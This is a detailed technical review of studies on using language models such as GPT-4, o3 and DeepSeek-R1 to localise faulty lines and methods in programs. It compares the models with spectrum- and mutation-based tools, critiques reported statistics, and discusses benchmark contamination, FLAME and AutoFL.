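SmartFL instead estimates the probability that each line is faulty, given one passing test and one failing test. It treats a computed value as certainly right if the line is correct, the values it uses are right, and the program should have executed the line. If any condition fails, SmartFL treats the value as a random pick. A random true-or-false value is right half the time, but a random number is almost always wrong, so SmartFL sets the chance of error for numbers at 99%.

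Suppose that only line 1 is faulty. Its condition is then equally likely to come out right or wrong in each test, and the chance of seeing this pass and this failure is about 1 in 4. If only line 2 is faulty, the pass would have to be a fluke, and the chance is about 1 in 50. SmartFL ends up with probabilities of 71%, 27% and 22% that lines 1, 2 and 3 are faulty. (These can add up to more than 100% because several lines may be faulty at once.)

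Line 3 of the example also produces true or false, so by the stated rule it should be right half the time when something is wrong. The developers give it the 99% figure instead. If line 3 is given one half, an exact calculation ranks the faulty condition last.

SmartFL still did well on real programs. Without being told which function contained the bug, it ranked a faulty statement first for 14% of the 835 bugs, compared with 6% for both Ochiai and the best mutation-based method. It averaged 205 seconds per bug, about half as long as the spectrum-based methods, while the mutation-based methods took about 13 hours. The 21% quoted earlier comes from a smaller set of bugs in four projects, also without being told the function.

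In their abstract, Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4 with error logs was 46.9% more accurate than SmartFL at Top-1. They got this figure by comparing the average number of functions localised per project, which was 23.13 for GPT-4 and 15.75 for SmartFL. But GPT-4's average covers six projects and SmartFL's covers only four, because its developers had not applied it to Mockito or Closure. GPT-4 localised 28.4 functions in Mockito and 22 in Closure, which raised its average. The fair comparison uses the 186 functions in the four shared projects:

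| Functions localised, of 186 | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-based (Ochiai) | 40 (22%) | 117 (63%) |
| Mutation-based (Ochiai) | 42 (23%) | 135 (73%) |
| SmartFL | 63 (34%) | 129 (69%) |
| GPT-4, code only | 61.2 (33%) | 118.6 (64%) |
| GPT-4 with test and error log | 88.4 (48%) | 143.4 (77%) |

With logs, GPT-4 now leads by 40% on its first guess (Top-1) and by 11% at Top-5. With code alone, it nearly ties with SmartFL at Top-1, finding 15.3 functions per project to SmartFL's 15.75, but at Top-5 it falls behind both SmartFL and the mutation-based method.

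GPT-4's tie with SmartFL is still impressive, since SmartFL needs tests and GPT-4 needed only the text of the function. But GPT-4 needed the results of a test run to beat SmartFL, so the tie doesn't support the view that it could replace the older tools by reading code alone.

### The error log matters more than the test

The second prompt contained the failing test and its error log. Wu and colleagues removed each in turn to see which one GPT-4 was using.

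| Information beyond the code | Top-1, of 280 | Top-5, of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 176.2 |
| Failing test only | 103.2 | 184.6 |
| Error log only | 136.8 | 211.4 |
| Both | 138.8 | 209.6 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the log. Adding the test as well makes no significant difference, although the researchers conclude that every part of the prompt helps.

This makes sense if GPT-4 was poor at working out what a test would do. The counting function's failing test gives the input [0] and the right answer, 0, but a reader still has to trace the code to learn that the function returns 1. The log includes that wrong answer, so GPT-4 can get it without tracing the code. If the program crashed, the log usually also lists the line numbers that led to the crash, and one of them may be in the faulty function. The totals combine crashes with wrong answers, so they don't show how often the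 log came close to identifying the faulty line.

The wording of the prompt also affected GPT-4's scores. When the researchers stopped asking for a reason for each suspicious line, its Top-5 score from code alone fell from 176.2 to 154.2. When they stopped asking it to rank the lines by suspicion, its Top-1 score with logs fell from 138.8 to 105.2, but its Top-5 score hardly changed, because it still listed much the same lines without putting the most likely first.

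Wu and colleagues also claim that error logs made GPT-4's answers more consistent from one run to the next, but their figures don't show this. They report a "variance" of 0.24 for GPT-4 with logs on Chart, which is just its success rate multiplied by its failure rate (0.59 × 0.41). The other projects' variances follow from their success rates in the same way, so they measure how often GPT-4 was right, not how often it changed its answer. The row of averages for GPT-4 with logs also repeats the values for Mockito, the project with the lowest variance. However, the totals varied little across the five runs. GPT-4 put a faulty line first for 92 to 100 functions from code alone, and for 135 to 145 with logs.

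### More code, worse results

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the whole class, which in Java groups related functions and usually fills one file. They had to leave out classes that were too long for GPT-4, which left 56 classes from five projects.

GPT-4 ranked a faulty line first in only 3.4 of the 56 classes (6%) when given just the code, and in 9.2 (16%) when also given the test and error log. Ochiai did so in 9, so the wider search reduced its score much less than GPT-4's. Ochiai ranked a faulty line among the first five in 21 classes and the mutation-based method in 24, compared with 17.6 for GPT-4 with logs.

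The tools can use test results to narrow down the longer list of lines. Ochiai gives a score of zero to any line that no failing test executes, which may rule out most of a class. GPT-4 in the code-only setting has no test results, so it has to consider every function in the class.

The researchers report that GPT-4 with logs did 49.9% worse than SmartFL on whole classes. They again mistakenly compared averages over different projects, five for GPT-4 and three for SmartFL, which this time made GPT-4 look worse than it was. On the three shared projects, GPT-4 localised 6.8 classes and SmartFL 11, so GPT-4 found 38% fewer. That difference is only about four classes, so neither percentage means very much. GPT-4 did far worse when given only the code, localising 2.8 classes.

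They also tried shorter excerpts, each containing one of the 528 faulty statements and at most five lines on either side. GPT-4 now named the faulty line first 51% of the time from code alone and 64% with logs, compared with 37% for Ochiai. At Top-5, Ochiai matched GPT-4 with logs at about 91%. Besides being short, the excerpts made the faulty line easier to guess, because it was in the middle unless it was near the start or end of the function.

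The success rate with code alone was 6% for a class, 34% for a function and 51% for a short excerpt. The three experiments count different things and use different bugs, so the exact ratios aren't reliable, but the rate clearly rose as the amount of code shrank. In 2023, GPT-4's ability to find bugs by reading was most useful to a programmer who already had a good idea where the problem was. Later systems instead let the model search a whole project for the function containing the bug.

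### Faults where the code is missing

GPT-4 and SmartFL often found different faults. On the 186 shared functions, GPT-4 with logs ranked 44 faults first that SmartFL missed, and SmartFL ranked 18 first that GPT-4 missed. Wu and colleagues report that both methods localised the other 124, which can't be right because SmartFL localised only 63 in total. The totals imply that both methods localised about 44 faults and both missed about 80.

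A programmer who used both methods and checked the first suggestion from each would find the fault in about 106 of the 186 functions, compared with 88 for GPT-4 alone. With five suggestions from each, the programmer would find the fault in about 166 functions (89%), but might have to read ten lines.

The researchers examined by hand 12 faults that SmartFL found and GPT-4 missed. In seven of them, the program lacked necessary logic, and the fix only added code.

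Such faults are hard to assign to a line. Suppose the counting function should skip empty entries in the list. It would crash on the first one, because Python cannot compare an empty entry with zero. All five existing lines are correct, and the fix is a new check between lines 2 and 3. Whoever grades an answer still has to choose an existing line as the faulty one, which could be line 2, where the check should follow, or line 3, where the crash happens.

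SmartFL probably has an advantage here because it works backwards from a wrong value, which some existing line produced. A model that compares code with familiar patterns can easily miss an omission, because no line looks odd and the model must infer which case the programmer forgot. GPT-4 could sometimes do this, as with the missing null check in the C functions.

The researchers chose the 12 faults because SmartFL had found them. The 80 or so faults that neither method ranked first could be of quite different kinds, so seven out of 12 doesn't mean that missing code explains most of GPT-4's failures.

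### Had GPT-4 seen these bugs before?

There is a real risk that GPT-4 was trained on the bugs in Defects4J, which has been public since 2014 and draws on popular projects. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so researchers have looked for signs of this contamination in other models.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *The GitHub Recent Bugs Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Debugging Applications*, searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model for code. For 59% of the 345 bugs they checked, the data contained at least 90% of either the faulty function or the test that reveals the bug. In some functions, the matching text ended exactly where the fix had changed the code, which suggests that StarCoder was trained on the fixed version. Lee and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI used similar training data.

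If memory were the main reason for GPT-4's success, it should do best on the projects that are most common in training data. Putting the two studies side by side gives no sign of this:

| Project | Bugs probably in StarCoder's training data | Functions where GPT-4 put a faulty line first, code only |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 92% | 18% |
| Lang | 79% | 34% |
| Chart | 72% | 52% |
| Math | 67% | 32% |
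| Closure | 35% | 21% |

GPT-4 did worst on Time, the project that overlaps most with StarCoder's training data. This is some evidence against the simplest worry, that GPT-4 did well because it had seen the projects' code in training. It doesn't settle the question, because there are only five projects, some have harder bugs than others, and StarCoder's data is only a stand-in for GPT-4's.

A model also may not remember a text it was trained on. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) tested memory more directly by giving nine open models part of a fixed file and checking whether each could continue it exactly for five tokens. CodeGen, an older model, was right 82% of the time on Defects4J and 48% on new Java projects from 2024. The newer Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% and 41% of the time. CodeGen also reproduced the rest of one Defects4J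 fix word for word, including the comments. Of the five bug collections tested, Defects4J showed the strongest signs of memorisation. However, a fixed file is nearly identical to the faulty one, so a model can score well by remembering the project without remembering the fix.

Another approach is to rewrite the code so that it does the same thing but no longer matches the remembered text. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, renamed variables and rearranged loops and conditions, then asked seven models to repair the bugs. All seven did worse on the rewritten Defects4J. GPT-4o fell from 66% to 62%, and the small Llama 3.1 fell by 16 percentage points. On GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 did no worse after rewriting.

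Memorisation would produce that pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that the model had repaired at least once in their original form. This favours lucky successes, so we should expect some decline on a second try even without memorisation. GitBug-Java had only 17 such bugs for GPT-4o and 37 for Claude 3.7, too few to rule out a fall of a few points. The experiment also measured repair rather than bug finding, and the models had a failing test and its error trace. Even if memorisation explains GPT-4o's whole drop, the drop is a small part of its score.

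Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, reach the opposite conclusion about Defects4J. They made small changes to the prompts of eight open code models and measured how suddenly the output got worse, on the theory that memorised answers get worse quickly. Defects4J scored between 0.2 and 0.4 on their scale, well below the 0.5 to 0.8 of other repair collections. They take this as a sign that the models had learned to generalise. The result makes heavy memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the models' answers may have been poor to begin with and had less room to get worse, or the models may have known the code well enough to recognise it after a small change.

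Wu and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that GPT-4 was not just remembering the fixes. One is that it performed poorly when given whole classes. This is weak evidence, since a model might recall a fix when it sees the function alone but not when the function is in a long file.

The better evidence is a new collection, StuDefects, of 77 Java programs that students submitted to a university course platform from 2022 onwards, after the September 2021 date that OpenAI gave for the end of GPT-4's training data. The student later corrected each program by changing one line, which identifies the fault. The programs average 26 lines, and GPT-4 saw the whole program but no test or error log.

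| Programs localised, of 77 | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-based (Ochiai) | 3 | 24 |
| Mutation-based (Ochiai) | 17 | 48 |
| GPT-4, code only | 26 | 46 |

GPT-4 put the faulty line first in 34% of the programs, the same share as on Defects4J. It again led on the first guess but lost that lead by the fifth, this time to the mutation-based method. So GPT-4 could find real faults in programs it had never seen, at least when the programs were short.

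The matching 34% doesn't prove that GPT-4's Defects4J score was free of contamination. Student programs with a single wrong line are probably easier than functions from a compiler. If so, GPT-4 should have scored higher on them, and the equal score could mean that memory helped it on Defects4J. The exercises were also ordinary, such as string handling and dynamic programming. Correct solutions to those are plentiful online, so GPT-4 had surely seen many of them, even though it had not seen the students' mistakes.

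Other researchers had the same worry and collected newer bugs. Lee and colleagues gathered 76 from Java projects, all fixed after September 2021. *ConDefects* (2023) provides programs from a coding contest, also written after that date, with the faulty statements marked. Such collections have to be updated constantly because each new model has a later training cut-off.

### Later models on whole files

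In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave four later models a harder version of the task. They supplied the whole Java file for each of 395 Defects4J bugs, without saying which function was faulty. They also used HumanEval-Java, a set of 163 short programs with seeded faults. Each model answered 13 times per bug.

The grading was much stricter than Top-1. An answer counted only if it named every line that the official fix changed and no others. The table gives the average success rate for a single attempt.

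| Exact answers | Short programs, code only | Defects4J, code only | Defects4J with bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46% | 3.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 38% | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 1.3% | 9.6% |

These scores can't be compared with GPT-4's 34% or even its 6%, because the task and the grading differ. Comparing the first two columns is more informative, since the models and grading are the same in both. The models exactly localised about half of the seeded faults in short programs, but fewer than one in twenty of the faults in real files.

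The language models still did better than tools that also read the code without running it. Xiao and colleagues compared them with PMD, a widely used static analyser for Java, and LineDef, a neural network that scores lines by how likely they are to be faulty. The score for this comparison gave partial credit by combining the share of named lines that were faulty with the share of faulty lines that were named. On Defects4J, the language models scored between 5% and 11% from code alone, while LineDef scored 2.3% and PMD 1.4%. PMD and LineDef also had some help, because the researchers gave them the number of lines to pick.

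Adding the bug report raised every model's success rate at least threefold. A bug report describes what went wrong when somebody used the program, so the models were no longer working from code alone. The report helps in much the same way as the error log helped GPT-4. A reader who knows the symptom can look for its cause instead of checking each line against a guess about what the programmer wanted.

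Telling the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. When the models were given bug reports and up to ten attempts, it raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 12% to 19% but lowered Gemini's from 24% to 19%. Answers also varied a lot between attempts, although the researchers had set the randomness to zero. Given only the code, each model gave at least two different answers for 71% to 87% of the Defects4J bugs.

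Accuracy fell sharply as the number of faulty lines rose. Given a bug report and ten attempts, Gemini exactly localised 46% of the files with one faulty line, 11% of those with two and 5% of those with three. It exactly localised none of the 106 files with four or more, and no other model managed more than 1.5% of them.

Some of that decline comes from the grading. Programmers can often fix a fault in several ways, so a model that understands the problem may still name different lines from those the official fix changed. An exact match becomes less likely as the number of lines in the fix grows. With partial credit, 41% of the lines Gemini named were faulty on average, and it named 33% of the faulty lines, which would give a programmer somewhere to start. All four models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do with a whole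 file.

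## Novice programs in three languages: GPT-4 beside twelve other models

Wu and colleagues had only 77 student programs that GPT-4 could not have seen. Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same kind, giving 1,509 short faulty programs in C, Java and C++ to thirteen language models. GPT-4 was one of the older models, and the newest was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

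### The programs and the prompt

Xu and colleagues took 503 programs from each of three collections. The C programs come from Codeflaws, a set of 3,902 faulty submissions to contests on the website Codeforces. In *Codeflaws*, Tan, Yi and colleagues compared each faulty program with its corrected version and sorted the faults into 39 classes, such as a wrong comparison operator. The Java programs come from ConDefects, whose contest entries date from October 2021 to September 2023. The C++ programs come from BugT, a new collection that Xu and colleagues gathered from a server that tests students' homework at the Beijing University of Chemical Technology. The server is on an internal network, so the thirteen models should not have seen its contents in training.

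To suit the smaller models, the researchers kept every prompt under 2,048 tokens, and the chosen programs average 33 to 36 lines. This makes the Java sample unusually easy to search, since *ConDefects* gives an average of 181 lines for the full collection. The Codeflaws selection is harder to understand, because Xu and colleagues dropped programs that were too long or would not compile, but the full Codeflaws collection also averages 36 lines, so length can hardly have ruled out seven programs in eight.

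The prompt casts the model as an algorithm teacher whose student has written a program that fails its tests. Like the code-only prompt of Wu and colleagues, it requests the program's purpose and a ranked list of suspicious lines with reasons, but the model must pick out all the candidates before ranking them. The model receives the complete code but no problem statement or test results. In one printed answer, the model guesses that the program reads some integers and calculates a probability, and reports that a loop should run while `j <= n` rather than `j < n`.

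Xu and colleagues also had to number the lines, because models sometimes picked the right line but gave the wrong number after skipping blank lines, comments or header lines when counting. The grading compared line numbers, so these answers would have counted as wrong.

It isn't clear which version of GPT-4 they used. They list a release date of April 2024, a year after GPT-4 launched, but also the 8,192-token limit of the original version.

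### Java and C++: reasoning models pull ahead

Each model answered five times per program, and the table gives the average number of faults localised.

| Faults localised, of 503 | Java (ConDefects), Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | C++ (BugT), Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 312 | 373 | 409 | 289 | 413 | 449 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 290 | 371 | 401 | 248 | 345 | 424 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 310 | 360 | 177 | 288 | 358 |
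| GPT-4 | 200 | 300 | 348 | 192 | 294 | 361 |
| GPT-3.5 | 148 | 248 | 290 | 133 | 223 | 278 |
| Spectrum-based (Ochiai) | 0 | 59 | 170 | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Mutation-based (Ochiai) | 84 | 228 | 300 | 2 | 46 | 135 |

GPT-4 put the faulty line first in 40% of the Java programs and 38% of the C++ programs, a little above the 34% that Wu and colleagues measured on student code. Its successor, GPT-4o, did no better overall. The reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did much better. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 but lacks its reasoning training, was close to GPT-4, putting the faulty line first in 215 Java programs and 209 C++ programs.

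Contamination probably explains little of o3's lead. By the dates Xu and colleagues give, o3's training data runs to June 2024 and could include all of ConDefects, while GPT-4's stops in March 2023. But o3 led GPT-4 by 112 programs on ConDefects and by 97 on BugT, which wasn't public at the time. The researchers have since released BugT, so newer models could have trained on it.

Xu and colleagues say models such as o3 are impractical for teaching partly because of their high cost, but their own figures don't support this very well. Each program cost 1.5 cents with o3, compared with 6.7 cents with GPT-4, although o3 took 52 seconds to answer and GPT-4 took 21.

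### Why the C programs look different

On Codeflaws, the reasoning models lose nearly all of their advantage.

| Faults localised, of 503 | C (Codeflaws), Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99 | 215 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 110 | 206 | 280 |
| GPT-4o | 101 | 213 | 287 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 198 | 266 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 194 | 240 |
| Spectrum-based (Ochiai) | 13 | 54 | 106 |
| Mutation-based (Ochiai) | 3 | 24 | 75 |

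GPT-3.5 put the faulty line first slightly more often than GPT-4 or o3. Models of such different ability all scored about 20%, so the cause is probably something in the collection. It is unlikely to be the programming language, because C and C++ are very similar in programs this simple.

Xu and colleagues suspect contamination, which could have helped the older models more. As evidence, they print a conversation with GPT-3.5. The model's output includes a claim to know Codeflaws and a correct description of one Codeforces problem, but it wrongly describes Codeflaws as a collection of deliberate security vulnerabilities. Contamination should raise scores, but GPT-3.5 found fewer faults in Codeflaws than in BugT, which can't have been in its training data.

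They also suggest that o3 overthinks simple faults. They looked at programs where GPT-3.5 succeeded and o3 failed, but many of the explanations they print are too vague to show any understanding of the fault. One is "Switch case handling might contain faults", and two others are warnings that a condition may not cover all edge cases. If overthinking were the cause, it would also have to harm o3 on short C programs but leave it far ahead on equally short Java and C++ programs.

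The missing problem statement probably matters more. One BugT program is meant to print Fibonacci numbers, but its loop stores every sum in `a[1]` instead of `a[i]`. A reader can recognise the purpose from the code and see the error at once. One Codeflaws program adds to a counter called `happy` when `arr[i]>=cum`, and a reader can't tell whether that condition is right without the contest rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ConDefects also consists of contest problems and the models had no problem statements there either.

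When o3 included the faulty line in its first five suggestions, it ranked that line first 76% of the time on ConDefects and 64% on BugT, but only 34% on Codeflaws. On Codeflaws, its third suggestion was right in more programs (62) than its second (54).

Differences in the kinds of fault could produce this pattern. ConDefects and BugT contain only faults that the student could fix by changing one line. Codeflaws has no such filter, so it can include missing code or faults spread over several lines, which are hard to assign to any one line. The answer key could also contain mistakes, though this is a guess. If the recorded line numbers were sometimes off by one or two, a correct first suggestion would count as a miss and a neighbouring line further down the list would count as a hit, which would hold down the scores of strong and weak models alike.

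Codeflaws is hard even for a model given more information. In *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models*, Farzandway and Ghassemi (2025) let a model try repeatedly, with test results, Ochiai scores and a record of its earlier attempts. It repaired 44.9% of the 3,902 programs, 3.6 percentage points more than GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting, which therefore repaired about 41%. Repairing a program usually involves finding the fault, so GPT-4's 18% at localisation looks low, though test results may account for some of the difference. I would not use the Codeflaws scores to rank the models.

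### Test-based tools that score below chance

The test-based tools do so badly in these tables that their scores need checking. Ochiai never ranked the faulty line first in the 503 Java programs, which average 33 lines, though picking one line at random would find it in at least 15 of them. On BugT, Ochiai ranked the faulty line in its top five for 20 programs, while five lines picked at random would include it for at least 76.

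Ties are probably the reason. In a short program with few branches, most lines get the same score, as in the counting function. If tied lines are all given the average or the last of the places they share, the faulty line will almost never rank first. *ConDefects* reports a better result for Ochiai on 944 Java programs from the same collection, where it ranked the faulty line first in 5.7% of programs and in the top five in 36.9%. The programs in the smaller sample are mostly shorter, which should have made the task easier.

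The mutation-based method's result on Java is a more believable comparison. It ranked 84 faults first, far fewer than GPT-4's 200, but it ranked 300 in the top five, more than GPT-3.5 did and not far below GPT-4's 348.

Xu and colleagues also compared which faults were ranked first by o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the two test-based methods, SBFL and MBFL. On Codeflaws, 37 faults were ranked first only by R1, 26 only by o3, 8 only by SBFL and 1 only by MBFL. Those 8 are more than half of the 13 faults that SBFL ranked first, so the tests did supply information that the models lacked. The researchers see the same pattern in the other collections, but SBFL can have added almost nothing there, because it ranked only one fault first in BugT and none in ConDefects.

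### How much GPT-4 depended on the prompt

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Xu and colleagues removed its five elements one at a time: the story about the teacher and student, the step-by-step procedure, the statement of the program's purpose, the reasons and the ranking. They tested GPT-4, o3 and R1 on 50 programs from each collection. Removing an element made little difference to the two reasoning models, o3 and R1, and sometimes improved their results. GPT-4 did worse whichever element was missing.

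GPT-4's performance dropped most without the story about the teacher and student. Its Top-1 score fell by 7 programs on ConDefects, 3 on Codeflaws and 5 on BugT. The percentages published with these losses imply starting scores of 9, 7 and 13, so the total fell from 29 to 14 out of 150 programs.

The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain. The starting score on ConDefects, 9 out of 50, is 18%, less than half of GPT-4's 40% in the main experiment, and a random sample would rarely score that low. The story also includes the information that the program has failed its tests, so removing the story may have hurt GPT-4 by making it less certain that there was a fault to find. If so, the role of teacher had little to do with the effect.

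Reasoning models probably need these instructions less because they work through the code anyway. But a poorly chosen prompt could apparently halve the number of faults GPT-4 found.

### Harder problems

Xu and colleagues then divided each collection into five groups of about 100 programs by problem difficulty. The table compares the hardest and easiest groups. Its figures are Top-5 scores. The original table labels them Top-1, but the figures for the five groups add up to the Top-5 totals.

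| Top-5, of about 100 | Codeflaws, hardest | Easiest | ConDefects, hardest | Easiest | BugT, hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27 | 55 | 37 | 75 | 40 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 65 | 56 | 89 | 74 | 89 |
| o3 | 44 | 64 | 71 | 91 | 94 | 95 |

GPT-4 was almost as good as o3 on the easiest Java problems but fell 15 programs behind on the hardest. Results on BugT show no steady trend with difficulty, and GPT-4 did worst in the second-easiest group, where it scored 50. Xu and colleagues conclude that BugT's problems may not be hard enough to challenge the best models.

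These ratings measure how hard a problem is to solve, not how hard a fault is to find. A program for a difficult problem can contain a trivial slip. But the purpose of the code is also harder to infer when the problem is difficult, and the models had to infer it.

### Ten novices rate the explanations

A student needs to understand a fault as well as know its line number. Xu and colleagues asked ten users of the Beijing server to rate explanations of 30 faults from BugT. Five of the users had one year of programming experience and five had three. They scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for readability, usefulness, conciseness, relevance and accuracy, without knowing that language models had written them.

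Open and closed models both averaged 4.36 for readability. Closed models scored higher on the other four criteria, and the largest gap was 0.30 points, for conciseness. The less experienced group gave higher marks on every criterion.

The ratings are weak evidence that the explanations help beginners. The researchers included only faults that both kinds of model had localised correctly, so nobody rated an explanation that pointed to the wrong line. The raters also saw the corrected program, the problem statement and the failing tests, and a stuck student would not have all of these. Approving an explanation with the answer in view is much easier than noticing that a confidently worded one is wrong. The less experienced group gave higher marks, perhaps because the explanations suit beginners, or perhaps because beginners are less able to spot flaws in them. An experiment in which students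 tried to fix their own programs, with and without the explanations, would be more informative.

### FLAME: adding the problem statement and a correct solution

A university that sets programming exercises already has their specifications and a collection of correct solutions. *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FLAME, a three-stage system that uses both.

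First, FLAME collects the problem statement, one failing test and a reference program. The test comes with the expected output and, if the faulty program gave a wrong answer, its actual output. To choose the reference program, FLAME converts the faulty program and earlier students' accepted solutions into lists of numbers that represent their content, then picks the solution whose list is most similar to the faulty program's. This should favour a solution that takes the same approach as the student's.

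Second, a language model copies out the faulty program and adds a marked comment at the end of each line it considers faulty, explaining the error, so it never has to give a line number. FLAME then matches the marked lines to the original text, in case the model has changed the spacing or added lines.

Third, FLAME combines six of these annotated copies, two each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each copy has one vote, which it divides equally among the lines it marks. If $A$ is the set of lines marked in one copy and $|A|$ is their number, the score of line $\ell$ is

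$$s(\ell) = \sum_{A \,:\, \ell \in A} \frac{1}{|A|}$$

If one copy marks only line 7 and another marks lines 7 and 12, line 7 scores 1.5 and line 12 scores 0.5. A model that marks many lines therefore adds little to each line's score.

Liu and colleagues tested FLAME on work from two courses at Beihang University. The first set has 1,500 C programs from a data structures course, averaging 72 lines. The second has 432 student compilers in C++ or Java, averaging 1,371 lines in 20 files. For comparison, they gave GPT-4.1 the prompts Wu and colleagues had written for GPT-4, with a failing test and its error log.

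| Share of programs localised | Data structures, Top-1 | Top-5 | Compilers, Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 62.7% | 84.6% | 42.4% | 66.0% |
| Without the problem statement | 57.1% | 77.3% | 35.0% | 50.9% |
| Without the failing test | 47.7% | 77.4% | 19.2% | 31.9% |
| Without the reference program | 58.8% | 79.2% | – | – |
| With DeepSeek-R1 only | 52.7% | 68.0% | 38.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with test and error log | 52.8% | 76.1% | 28.9% | 50.5% |
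| Spectrum-based (Ochiai) | 10.6% | 30.5% | 15.7% | 33.8% |

The reference program adds 4 percentage points at Top-1, compared with 6 for the problem statement and 15 for the failing test. The 4 points may understate its value, because the problem statement and the reference program both show what the code should do, so one can partly replace the other. Liu and colleagues never removed both together. They had no reference programs for the compilers because students design compilers in too many different ways.

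The row without the failing test comes closest to the code-only setting. In that row, the models had the code, the problem statement and, for the data structures course, another student's solution. They ranked a faulty line first in nearly half of the short programs but in fewer than one in five of the compilers. So a good specification doesn't make up for a missing test when the program is long.

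FLAME's results also depend heavily on voting. With R1 as its only model, FLAME did no better at Top-1 on the data structures programs than GPT-4.1, which was given neither the problem statement nor a reference program. On the compilers, FLAME with only R1 was still 10 points ahead of GPT-4.1.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of FLAME's success to marking lines instead of numbering them. When they asked for line numbers, Top-1 on the data structures programs fell from 62.7% to 15.8%. They also report that the numbers were often still unreliable when they numbered the lines in advance, as Xu and colleagues had done. If so, the scores in the thirteen-model comparison may be too low. But the method they ran with GPT-4.1, which they also class as predicting line numbers, reached 52.8%. So the drop probably came partly from the particular prompt or models, as well as from a general weakness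 with numbers.

One of the researchers checked a sample of explanations for faults that FLAME had ranked in its top five. The explanations were correct in 59 of 65 data structures programs and 52 of 55 compilers. As with the ten novices, the sample leaves out the faults that FLAME missed. Every program in both studies was faulty, so neither study measures false alarms on correct student code.

Some of FLAME's failures were near misses. In one program, the student had forgotten to update the variable `ans`. FLAME explained this correctly but marked the line that prints `ans`, which the grading counted as wrong. FLAME failed completely on other programs, such as a 1,900-line compiler that mishandled brackets in function arguments. There it marked several correct lines as faulty and gave misleading reasons.

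## Whole projects: letting the model search for the faulty method

Wu and colleagues always chose the code that GPT-4 read. When they gave it code alone, its Top-1 score fell from 34% with single functions to 6% with whole classes. A programmer whose test has just failed often doesn't know which class to look in. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of LLM-Based Fault Localization*, Kang, An and Yoo (2023) note that projects used in debugging research can have 96,000 lines of code, far more than even the larger version of GPT-4 could take in.

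Longer prompts have not solved this. In *RGFL*, Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) put the mathematics library SymPy at nearly 12 million tokens. They also argue that even when a whole project fits in the prompt, including it all is often counterproductive because irrelevant code distracts the model from the cause of the bug.

Kang and colleagues' solution was AutoFL, which lets the model request pieces of the project as it needs them. Their first version used GPT-3.5. Kang, An and Yoo (2024) added repeated runs, GPT-4 and Python projects.

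### How AutoFL searches

AutoFL tries to name the faulty method (a function that belongs to a class), not the faulty line. It starts from one failing test. The prompt contains the error message, the test's code up to the statement that failed, and the stack trace, which lists the method calls in progress when the test failed.

The model can then call four functions. One lists the classes that the failing test ran, and another lists the methods it ran in a given class. The other two return a method's source code and its documentation. The model can make up to ten calls, choosing each one after seeing the results of the last. When the researchers allowed twenty, GPT-3.5 often ran out of prompt space and performance fell by half.

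AutoFL works in two stages. The model first explores the code and explains how the bug arises. It then has to name the method or methods most likely to be at fault, without calling any more functions.

One Defects4J bug involves `BigDecimal`, a Java class for exact decimal numbers. A test checks that `EqualsBuilder`, a class for comparing objects, treats 2.0 and 2.00 as equal, but it doesn't. The model listed the executed classes and methods, read two methods of `EqualsBuilder`, and correctly identified `append` as the faulty one. According to Kang and colleagues, its explanation was that the code compared references (whether two variables point to the same object) instead of values. That explanation is partly wrong, because Java's standard comparison for `BigDecimal` does compare values, but it also compares the number of decimal places, so 2.0 and 2.00 count as different.

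### Which inputs come from running tests

AutoFL does not work in the code-only setting, although the model spends much of its time reading code.

| What the model receives | What a test run contributes |
|---|---|
| Code of the failing test | Which test fails, and at which statement |
| Error message and stack trace | Everything |
| Lists of executed classes and methods | Everything |
| Source code and documentation of methods | Which methods the model can ask for |

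The lists of executed methods narrow the search before the model reads anything, just as records of executed lines narrow it for Ochiai. But AutoFL needs no passing tests, so it uses less information than spectrum-based methods normally do.

Kang and colleagues sorted 345 Defects4J bugs by how visible the faulty method was at the start. It appeared in the stack trace for only 81 of them (23%). For 178 (52%), it was neither in the trace nor among the methods that the test called directly, so the model had to find it by searching. GPT-3.5 searched only slightly more in those cases, making 0.6 more calls on average than for the bugs where the method was visible in both places.

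### Ranking by agreement between runs

AutoFL combines several runs by giving each run one vote, split equally among the methods it names, and dividing each method's total by the number of runs. FLAME later used the same rule for lines, but without the division. Suppose the first of five runs names methods A and B, the second and third name only B, the fourth names B and C, and the fifth names D. Method B scores (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.6, D scores 0.2, and A and C score 0.1 each. AutoFL ranks A ahead of C because an earlier run named it, and adds the executed methods that no run named to the end of the list.

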